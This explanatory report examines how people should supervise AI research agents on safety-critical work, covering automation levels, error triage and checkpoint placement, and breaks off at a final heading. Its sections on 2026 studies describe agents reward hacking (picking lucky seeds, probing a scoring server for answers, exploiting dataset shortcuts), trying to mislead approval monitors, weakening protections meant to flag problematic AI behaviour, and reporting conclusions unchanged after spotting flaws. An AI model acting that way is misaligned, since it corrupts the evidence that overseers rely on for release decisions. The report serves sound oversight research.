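# Choosing how closely to supervise AI agents doing safety-critical research

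## Supervisory control and what AI research agents do

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out the steps of research (proposing, coding, running, analysing, writing) with little human input between them. AI companies now let these agents run for days at a time, and some of their work bears on whether an AI system is safe to use. The people responsible for that work haven't done it themselves, so they must decide how much of it to check, when to check it, and what to do if they find something wrong. Pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators have faced a version of this problem for decades. The engineers and psychologists who studied them call the arrangement supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, rather than doing the work by hand.

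### The supervisor's functions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, trace the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. A nuclear power plant is at the other extreme. Its electronics trigger the emergency systems in a severe fault, while its operators take the follow-up actions and handle milder failures themselves.

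Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. Instructing means translating that plan into a form the computer can execute. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments, while intervening means interrupting it to stop a task, start another or take over by hand. Learning means using the experience to plan better next time. The functions form loops of different lengths. An adjustment made while monitoring takes effect almost at once, after an intervention the supervisor goes back to writing new instructions, and what the supervisor learns may not change a plan until much later. With a research agent, the shortest loop might be correcting a setting in a running experiment, and the longest might be redesigning the next study.

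In a later short statement in *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis is probably the hardest of the six in research. An operator who suspects a stuck valve knows roughly what the pressure should be, but the right result of an experiment isn't known in advance, so a surprising number may be a discovery or a bug.

Supervisory control has a loose and a strict sense, and research agents fall under the strict one. In the loose sense, the computer translates a command into detailed steps and executes them regardless of what happens. In the strict sense, it takes in new information and acts on it, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. A research agent does this when it meets an error message, rewrites its code and reruns the experiment without anyone approving the rewrite. Sheridan and Hennessy point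 out that the two may look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer in both cases. They also concede that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and might be unable to weigh all of it even with full access. Supervision is therefore always selective, and the practical problem is how to choose what to check.

They had in mind aircraft, ships, undersea vehicles, chemical plants and factory robots. Engineers could write down much of how these machines behave, but nobody can do that for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary English and writes its own programs. The five functions still describe the supervisor's job well enough. Findings about how well people do that job need separate evidence before anyone applies them to supervising research.

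### Levels and stages of automation

A machine's level of automation is how much of a task it does without a person. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, paraphrased below.

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
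|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision already made | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it before acting | Has time to stop it |
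| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Reads the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges a report necessary | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report it | Has no assured part |

Most current ways of working with agents fit somewhere on this scale. An approval prompt, where the agent asks a person to allow a single action, is level 5. An agent that works overnight and leaves a full account in the morning is at level 7. An agent can easily reach level 9 by accident. If it tries thirty analyses and writes up three, it has decided that the supervisor need not know about the other twenty-seven.

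Assigning a single level of automation to a whole system is crude. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level. For example, a supervisor might let an agent find and summarise five hundred papers unwatched, which is high automation of the first two stages, but require it to get permission before deleting a dataset. Under this model, designers should judge any such combination mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions going wrong.

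Critics of the scale object that it has only one dimension, so any control the machine gains is control the person loses. In practice, the two sides often depend on each other. A supervisor can step in usefully only if the agent has kept legible records, and an agent with an ambiguous instruction can proceed sensibly only if someone answers its question. Two projects at level 7 may differ completely in these respects. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that human factors models were of little use in predicting how people and automation would perform. The levels are useful for describing an arrangement but are a poor basis for forecasting how many errors it will let through.

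### What an agent does in a research project

A research project also has stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own researchers use agents, adopts a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI with six phases:

- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where resources go.
- **Design** the research idea and its engineering specification.
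- **Build** the code and the datasets.
- **Run** the training or the tests, and keep the hardware going.
- **Analyse** the experiments and the models.
- **Communicate** findings, status and decisions.

Agents have taken on more work in some of these phases than in others. At OpenAI, code was the largest category of agent work in January 2026. It grew through August, and technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text the agents produced. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI judged that it had by then reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

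OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier" and dated 18 November, estimates how much of this happens unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% when writing the code that runs a finished model and serves its answers to users.

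OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise could reflect better delegation as well as better agents. The figures also depend on how success is judged. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged it, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That analysis also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. A supervisor also needs to know how often work that looks finished is wrong, which a success rate does not measure.

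The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of about 45 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). On an average day, over two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point. Running time doesn't measure output, and some of those hours were presumably spent waiting for results, but nobody can read 45 hours of work in a day. Anthropic, another large AI developer, estimated the share of its AI research and development work that its Claude models led, meaning that they completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It estimated that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

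### Safety-critical research

Research is safety-critical when people rely on its results to make a system safe or to judge that it is safe, so that an unnoticed error can lead to harm. This depends on how the results are used rather than on the subject matter. For example, a script that counts wrong answers is ordinary code while a researcher is exploring an idea, but it becomes safety-critical once its output is used to decide whether to release a model.

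Errors in agents' work sometimes reach finished documents. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Those manuscripts were public and mathematicians had good reason to check them line by line, whereas an internal safety test may have only one reader. Agents can also damage safeguards. EconoTimes cites an October OpenAI incident report in which two internal coding agents weakened protections meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

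### An invented example

The following case is invented, though nothing in it is far from current practice. A company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it can catch the model lying. It has a detector, a program that reads each answer and flags the ones it scores as deceptive. Four agents have ten days to test it:

- The **builder** assembles 2,000 answers from the model, 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest, and labels them.
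- The **runner** writes the test code and applies the detector to the answers.
- The **attacker** looks for ways of prompting the model that produce lies the detector misses.
- The **analyst** works out the results and writes the report.

A release committee reads only that report. It allows the model to be released if the detector flags at least 95% of the deceptive answers and no more than 1% of the honest ones. One researcher supervises the agents and can give the project two hours a day. The agents run around the clock, so the project has 960 agent-hours and 20 hours of supervision, a ratio of 48 to 1.

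A small mistake can change the decision. Suppose the builder takes 400 of its 1,000 deceptive answers from the collection used to train the detector. The detector flags all 400, along with 552 of the 600 that are new to it. The analyst reports a rate of 95.2%, and the model passes if the honest answers cause no trouble. The mistake causes no crash or arithmetic error, but the detector catches only 92% of new deceptive answers, the only ones that matter after release.

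### Four choices inside "how closely"

The researcher would not know what to do if told to "supervise this project closely," because the phrase covers four choices that can be made independently.

One choice in supervising an agent is the unit of review: a single command, a file of code, a completed phase, or the final report. The unit determines which errors the reviewer can see. Someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time may see it open a file and copy 400 lines, and neither action looks wrong. Any overlap with the training data shows up only when someone compares the two whole datasets. The right unit also depends on the task. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a literature review, where the researcher must look for conflicting evidence that the system overlooked and for claims that the cited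 papers do not support. In a data analysis, the researcher must establish which methods the system used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced.

How often to check is a separate choice. The researcher could look in every hour, once a day, or only at checkpoints, the fixed points where work waits for review before it continues. These are all intermittent supervision, in which the agents work unwatched between checks. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that how much an operator checks depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts the system can spend long hours on low-level functions, while one who trusts it wrongly can become complacent, checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant. A supervisor can also tighten or loosen control as the work goes on.

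Reviews also vary in depth. A reviewer can skim the analyst's summary, read the code, run it again, or rebuild the result from the raw answers. Current checks tend to be shallow. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts by researchers, most of them at US universities, of a task they had done with an AI tool. In more than half of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see if it worked. Few mentioned automated tests or asking a colleague to look. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not associated with the methods they reported using. These were mostly people checking single pieces of code in 2025, so the share may differ among people who oversee long-running agents. But running the code would not have exposed the builder's mistake, because the code runs without errors.

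The more often a supervisor checks an agent's work, the less time they have for each check. Twenty hours is enough to review 1,200 approval prompts at one minute each, or to reconstruct five results at four hours each. An observer could fairly call either one close supervision, but the two would catch almost entirely different errors.

The last choice is who may stop the work. A reviewer who finds the overlap on day four but can only leave a comment has less control than one who can halt the runner before it works for three days on a faulty dataset. In the invented project, only the researcher may stop an agent, and may do so at any time, but is not watching the runs for most of each day. The committee may refuse the release but cannot intervene in the project, and the agents may raise concerns but cannot halt one another.

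## Sorting research errors by who can catch them and what they cost

The researcher in the hypothetical project has twenty hours, which is too little to check everything that four agents do in ten days. Before deciding when to check the agents' work, the researcher needs a list of possible errors and a way to tell which ones are worth a person's time.

### Listing the errors

A workable list gives, for each phase of the project, the errors that could leave the final number looking plausible. The entries should be specific enough to check. "Bad data" is too vague, but a researcher who reads "the builder labels honest mistakes as deceptive" knows which file to open and what to look for.

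People tend to think of errors they have made themselves, so it helps to borrow from catalogues of agents' errors. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of AI model and supporting software on 100 tasks drawn from published science. They sorted the failures in these 800 runs into 45 patterns, by research stage and by cause. The patterns include experiments that do not test the stated hypothesis and reports that leave out negative results. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) has a shorter list, including some errors that are easy to overlook because nothing crashes, such as running an experiment on very few samples or writing a script but never running it. The list should also include experiments that run but don't answer anything.

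### Three questions for each error

For each entry, the researcher asks whether an automatic test would catch the error, whether someone could undo it, and which decision it would affect.

An automatic test is a program that passes or fails the work without anyone reading it. If no test exists yet, it helps to ask whether someone could write one. In the invented project, a few lines of code could compare the builder's answers with the detector's training data and find the 400 duplicates, as long as the builder had not reworded them. Once the code is written, running the check takes the researcher almost no effort. The agent whose work is being checked must not be able to edit the test, since it may change a failing test instead of fixing the fault.

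How hard an error is to undo often depends on when someone finds it. Relabelling some answers might take an hour on day two, but on day nine it also means repeating every run since then. Other errors are permanent as soon as they happen, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a dataset. If agents adjust a detector until it does well on the test answers, those answers can no longer show how well it works, and the project needs new ones.

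To find which decision an error could affect, the researcher traces it to whoever will act on the result, here usually the release committee. An error that makes the detector look worse than it is may delay a release, while one that makes it look better may lead the committee to release a model whose lies go unnoticed. An error is also more likely to change the decision when the result is close to the threshold. The analyst's 95.2% is only two flagged answers above the committee's minimum, so three flags counted by mistake are enough to change the outcome.

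| Possible error | Would an automatic test catch it? | Can someone undo it? | What decision does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner's script skips 50 answers | Yes, by counting answers in and results out | Yes, with a rerun | Release |
| The builder reuses 400 answers from the detector's training data | Yes, by comparing the two collections | Yes, until release | Release |
| The builder labels honest mistakes as deceptive | No, someone has to read a sample | Yes, until release | Release |
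| All the deceptive answers are lies that the model was told to tell | No, someone has to judge whether that matters | Yes, until release | Release |
| An agent deletes the only copy of the raw answers | Only after the damage | No | Release, because nobody can recheck the result |
| The attacker spends two days rewording one prompt | Partly, by measuring how similar the prompts are | No, the time has gone | How to use the remaining days |
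| A chart in the report has the wrong axis label | Sometimes | Yes | None |

The researcher uses these answers to decide how to handle each error. If a test would catch an error, the researcher has the test written before the agents start. Finding out on day six that the raw answers are gone would be too late, so the researcher removes the agents' permission to delete them. The axis label can be fixed later. Most of the twenty hours should go to checking the labelling and the origin of the lies, because no test will catch errors in those two and they could put an unsafe model into use. How many hours each needs depends partly on detection probability, the chance that one review finds an error that is present.

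### What tests catch and what they miss

Automatic tests stop many errors in agents' work, though often minor ones. In five runs of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system in which a team of agents writes and checks papers, the tests stopped 85 errors, ranging from citation keys with no matching reference to tables too wide for their column. The agent responsible fixed each one within the same stage. The tests could not detect every fault, but AI critics that looked at the figures sent one back because its vertical axis started at 50 and exaggerated a drop.

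Fei and colleagues counted 12,712 instances of their 45 failure patterns across the 800 runs, about 16 per run. Only 7.9% were engineering faults of this mechanical sort. In 77.5% of runs the agent drew a conclusion that its method did not support, and in 72.1% the code differed from the method described in the report. A test that only checks whether the code runs would miss both of these problems.

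Someone with access to the files could still find many of these errors, because the agent's own run directory usually contained the evidence against the claim. An AI judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had marked in 50 runs. A judge that could open the code, logs and data and followed a structured checklist found 80.7%, though the checklist probably accounts for some of the gain. Even so, a release committee that reads only the final report would struggle to notice that the report and the files disagree.

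Often the agent has already found the error. In 82.5% of runs, it identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge produced this figure, and Fei and colleagues treat the pattern as one of their less certain findings. But *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports something similar on a much smaller scale. In two of four incidents where agents gamed a score, they described the trick in their own reports before the operator noticed it in the results. Searching the agents' notes for admitted flaws is therefore one of the checks that take the least effort, although it can't catch flaws that the agent never noticed.

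### Nine agents and a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that nearly replaced the supervisor's judgement with an automatic score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

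The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they were free to invent new methods while the people tuned known ones, and because they could submit answers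 to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions in effect turned their test data into data for choosing among methods, which tends to inflate the best score.

Results on other data were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the agents' best method. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect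 that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

The agents also raised the score without solving the problem, a behaviour known as reward hacking. They did it in four ways:

- They found shortcuts in the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right.
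- They selected random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. In an extreme case an agent tried many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.
- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, and so needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.

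The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours. The team did detect and disqualify the gamed entries.

An automatic test that agents can see and repeatedly try to beat becomes a poor check on errors that raise the score. Wen and colleagues recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. In the invented project, the researcher could set aside 200 deceptive answers, tell no agent about them, and use them once at the end.

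The study also found that a team whose agents each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction progressed faster and finished higher than a team without directions. Agents without directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a workflow (propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it, train, analyse) made agents do worse than letting them choose their own process. When free to choose, they tested doubtful assumptions with small experiments before committing to full training. The workflow finding comes from preliminary experiments during development, which the researchers did not validate at full scale. It is a reason to try specifying the goal and leaving the steps open, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to make that a rule.

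### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), made the score harder to game. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They submitted trained models rather than answers, and never saw the test examples.

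Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests that yield a score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. A further benchmark was hidden from the agents. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so that the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result. Two AI monitors read the code, one checking for forbidden data and the other for differences from the paper.

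The winning methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. All ten also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

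They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 achieved 65% of the possible improvement on automated behavioural audits, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging about work at production scale than the April null result, but it covers only the ten failures that the audits measured, and the team did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

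Using several benchmarks made a large difference to what automatic tests could catch. When a team optimised against a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model processes), its winning solution achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the solution achieved −11.9% and 2.0%, though it did well on a fourth. No one could have predicted these results from the first score alone.

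The other result concerns small errors. A method failed the general ability check only if it scored below the untrained model by more than sampling error could explain. With a few hundred questions per benchmark, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. All ten winning methods passed, even though each reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved. The invented detector has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 1,000 deceptive answers, chance can move a measured rate of 95% by about 1.4 points either way, so a pass at 95.2% is weak evidence that the true rate is above 95%.

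Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method. An AI monitor counted the cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating it could recognise.

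This study found no benefit from human direction. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that began without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either, because they converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. In April, the directions were vague hints and the comparison involved one team of each kind. The August agents also used a newer model and started from a shared survey of the literature, which may have served the same purpose as a human hint. No experiment has tested these explanations separately, so a supervisor can't assume that setting directions will improve the results.

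### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Both Anthropic studies dealt with problems that a computer could score, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about problems where that is impossible. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically wrong on others, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether a future AI system is safe. The paper argues that automated research could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it, and gives five reasons why agents' errors may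 be harder to find than people's.

Developers train agents partly on human approval. Where reviewers can't tell whether work is correct, this training rewards work that looks correct, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. The April agents did something similar within a single project when they kept finding whatever the score didn't penalise, though they were optimising against a program rather than a human reader.

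Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Wen and colleagues failed to predict any of their agents' tricks, which fits this argument, although one of those tricks, selecting lucky seeds, is also familiar among human researchers.

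Agents' errors are also more likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. This kind of correlation is already visible. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery followed the same basic approach, and the most frequent failures Fei and colleagues recorded were much the same across all eight systems.

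The volume of research also makes errors harder to catch, because reviewers must work faster and a larger body of evidence can hide more connections. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three cases at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions.

The last reason, which is still speculative, is that future safety arguments may use concepts people cannot follow at all. Wen and colleagues could understand their agents' ideas, and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have.

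In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company that wrongly concludes a dangerous system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. This is the strongest part of their case, and it applies to human errors too. They support their claim that agents' errors are harder to find more by argument than by measurement, and they report no experiment in which the same reviewers look for both human and agent errors. They also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The 800 runs suggest the same, because the agent had often written the flaw down.

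### The more hopeful case

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people ask whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its results mean, and they can test an interpretation by running another experiment. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and overall safety arguments, they can do little except think and argue.

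Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, and people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Carlsmith thinks AI is in some ways easier to study than biology or physics, because researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. Agents could therefore do a lot of empirical work first, including work on evaluation itself. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Better evaluation methods would then make it safer to hand over conceptual research.

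Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A manager reviewing a colleague's code can usually assume that the colleague was trying to write good code, and needs to look only for honest mistakes. It is harder to get evidence that an agent was trying to do good work, so its output needs closer checking. Carlsmith hopes to partly make up for this lack of evidence by studying how agents behave on tasks that people can check, and using this to predict their behaviour on tasks that people can't.

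The two Anthropic studies partly support Carlsmith. Agents gamed the scores, but researchers caught them with ordinary methods such as new datasets and reading the code. However, both studies belong mostly to his easiest category. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the categories overlap, because even a task that looks clear-cut contains many small judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) is partly conceptual, and that a flaw in one may leave no chance to try again. They therefore disagree mainly about how much of the work experiments can settle before a decision depends on it.

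*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) adds a category that Carlsmith's division leaves out: direct work on making a particular AI system better behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 did this kind of work when it wrote training data for a version of Opus 4.8. An error in such work can affect the model itself as well as the report about it, so the researcher has to check both.

For the invented project, the dispute is about the table row on lies the model was told to tell. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other. A detector might likewise catch one and miss the other, and on day one the researcher can only have an opinion about whether it will. But if the builder collects 200 lies that the model told under pressure, without an instruction to lie, the runner can measure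 how many the detector flags. Someone still has to read those 200 answers and decide whether they are lies.

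## Placing checkpoints in a research project

A checkpoint has to come before the work that depends on what it examines. A labelling mistake that takes an hour to fix on day two can mean redoing a week of runs if it is found on day nine.

### Where to stop the work

A checkpoint usually works best at the last point where a mistake is still easy to fix, which is often the boundary between two phases. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that looks for ways to improve ad-ranking models. At every stage boundary, an engineer can approve the work, request changes or end the session. This lets the engineer catch an invented code change before training starts, and a badly calibrated evaluation before the agent writes a proposal based on it.

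Some consequential steps fall in the middle of a phase. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geographic data that needs a person's permission before it uses login credentials, downloads very large files or adds synthetic data to a study. The agent also needs approval for its research direction, its account of the findings before it writes the paper, and the final submission.

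A supervisor should also consider how well automatic checks cover each stage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the stages where agents do most on their own are not always the ones with the soundest checks. Stages with weak checks include reviewing and closed-loop research, in which an agent's results determine its next experiment. There, one language model often judges another, and only one of the nine most autonomous systems relied on an external check. An hour of human review is probably more useful at such a stage than at one where a program can check whether the work is right.

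These are designers' rules of thumb. A May 2026 experiment tested placement directly by changing only where the checkpoints were.

### Seven schedules on ten topics

AutoResearchClaw is a program that takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (*AutoResearchClaw*, 2026) ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human involvement. A model scored each paper from 1 to 10, and papers scoring 5 or more counted as accepted. The acceptance rates cover only valid runs, so the last column below converts them into papers accepted out of all ten topics.

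| Schedule | Where a person steps in | Interventions | Valid runs | Mean quality | Acceptance rate | Accepted out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | The Gate-Only stages, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and paper draft | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
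| Thorough | The end of each of eight phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

Six targeted checkpoints gave a mean quality of 7.27, compared with 5.19 for approval at all 23 stages and 4.03 for no supervision.

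CoPilot's six checkpoints are divided into an early half (Pre-Experiment) and a late half (Post-Experiment), which fixed different problems. Early guidance mostly made plans feasible. On one topic, the agent had designed an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions, and the guidance cut it to 60 and specified the statistical tests. But an agent can run a feasible experiment and still overstate the results, and early checks alone barely raised mean quality.

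Late guidance kept the conclusions within what the experiment had measured. It produced some of the strongest individual papers, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiment hadn't collected. Across all seven schedules, 11 of the 13 invalid runs ended at the drafting stage, where the program stops if it has no usable measurements to write about. The problems had started earlier, with missing software, datasets that would not load, or plans too large for the time available. Someone who first checks the work at the draft learns of these problems after the computing time has been used.

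### An experiment that returned only zeros

One of the ten topics was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data. In the unsupervised run, the agent compared eight versions and measured an estimation bias of exactly zero and no variance for all of them, so the experiment could not show which was best. The program logged a warning that the conditions were identical, but the run continued and produced a complete paper. Another automatic check rejects numbers that don't appear in the experiment's records, but the zeros were real measurements, so the paper passed.

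In the CoPilot run, the agent had guidance to check that the versions gave different results, that the slowest version could finish within the time limit, and that every claim in the paper appeared in the logs. The agent compared nine procedures and found differences between them. The run scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the paper full of zeros.

The guidance described the fault that ruined the unsupervised run, and a supervisor who had never seen that fault might not think to ask about it. The program had already detected the problem, so an easier remedy would have been to make its warning stop the run. A person could then have understood the problem in a minute. Checkpoints can therefore be triggered by events as well as scheduled in advance.

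### How much of CoPilot's lead holds up

The averages overstate CoPilot's performance because they omit failed runs. CoPilot failed to produce a valid paper on two of its ten topics, while Step-by-Step had no failures. If a failed run counts as zero, which is harsh on a scale that starts at 1, CoPilot's mean falls to 5.82 and Step-by-Step's stays at 5.19. The omitted failures do not explain CoPilot's whole lead, because on matched topics it scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step and 3.21 higher than no supervision.

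Chance could also explain much of the difference between schedules. CoPilot had seven papers accepted and Step-by-Step had five. If the runs are independent, a gap at least that large would arise about two times in three even if the schedules were equally good. The counts of valid runs in the table also appear to vary by chance. Post-Experiment and Full-Auto are the same until the results are in, and most failures began before then, yet one had six valid runs and the other eight.

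Human reviewers might have ranked the papers differently. In the cross-validation case, the scores came from the program's own quality check, and CoPilot's guidance covered the stage when that check runs. A high score from a model is also weaker evidence that a paper is correct than a successful replication would be.

The number of interventions is unclear because the paper's results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot allowed extra pauses when the program was uncertain, which may explain some of the difference. If the larger figures are right, CoPilot needed about two thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step, rather than about a quarter. The text also describes Gate-Only as the only schedule with ten valid runs, but the table shows ten for Step-by-Step too.

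### Why approving every stage did worse

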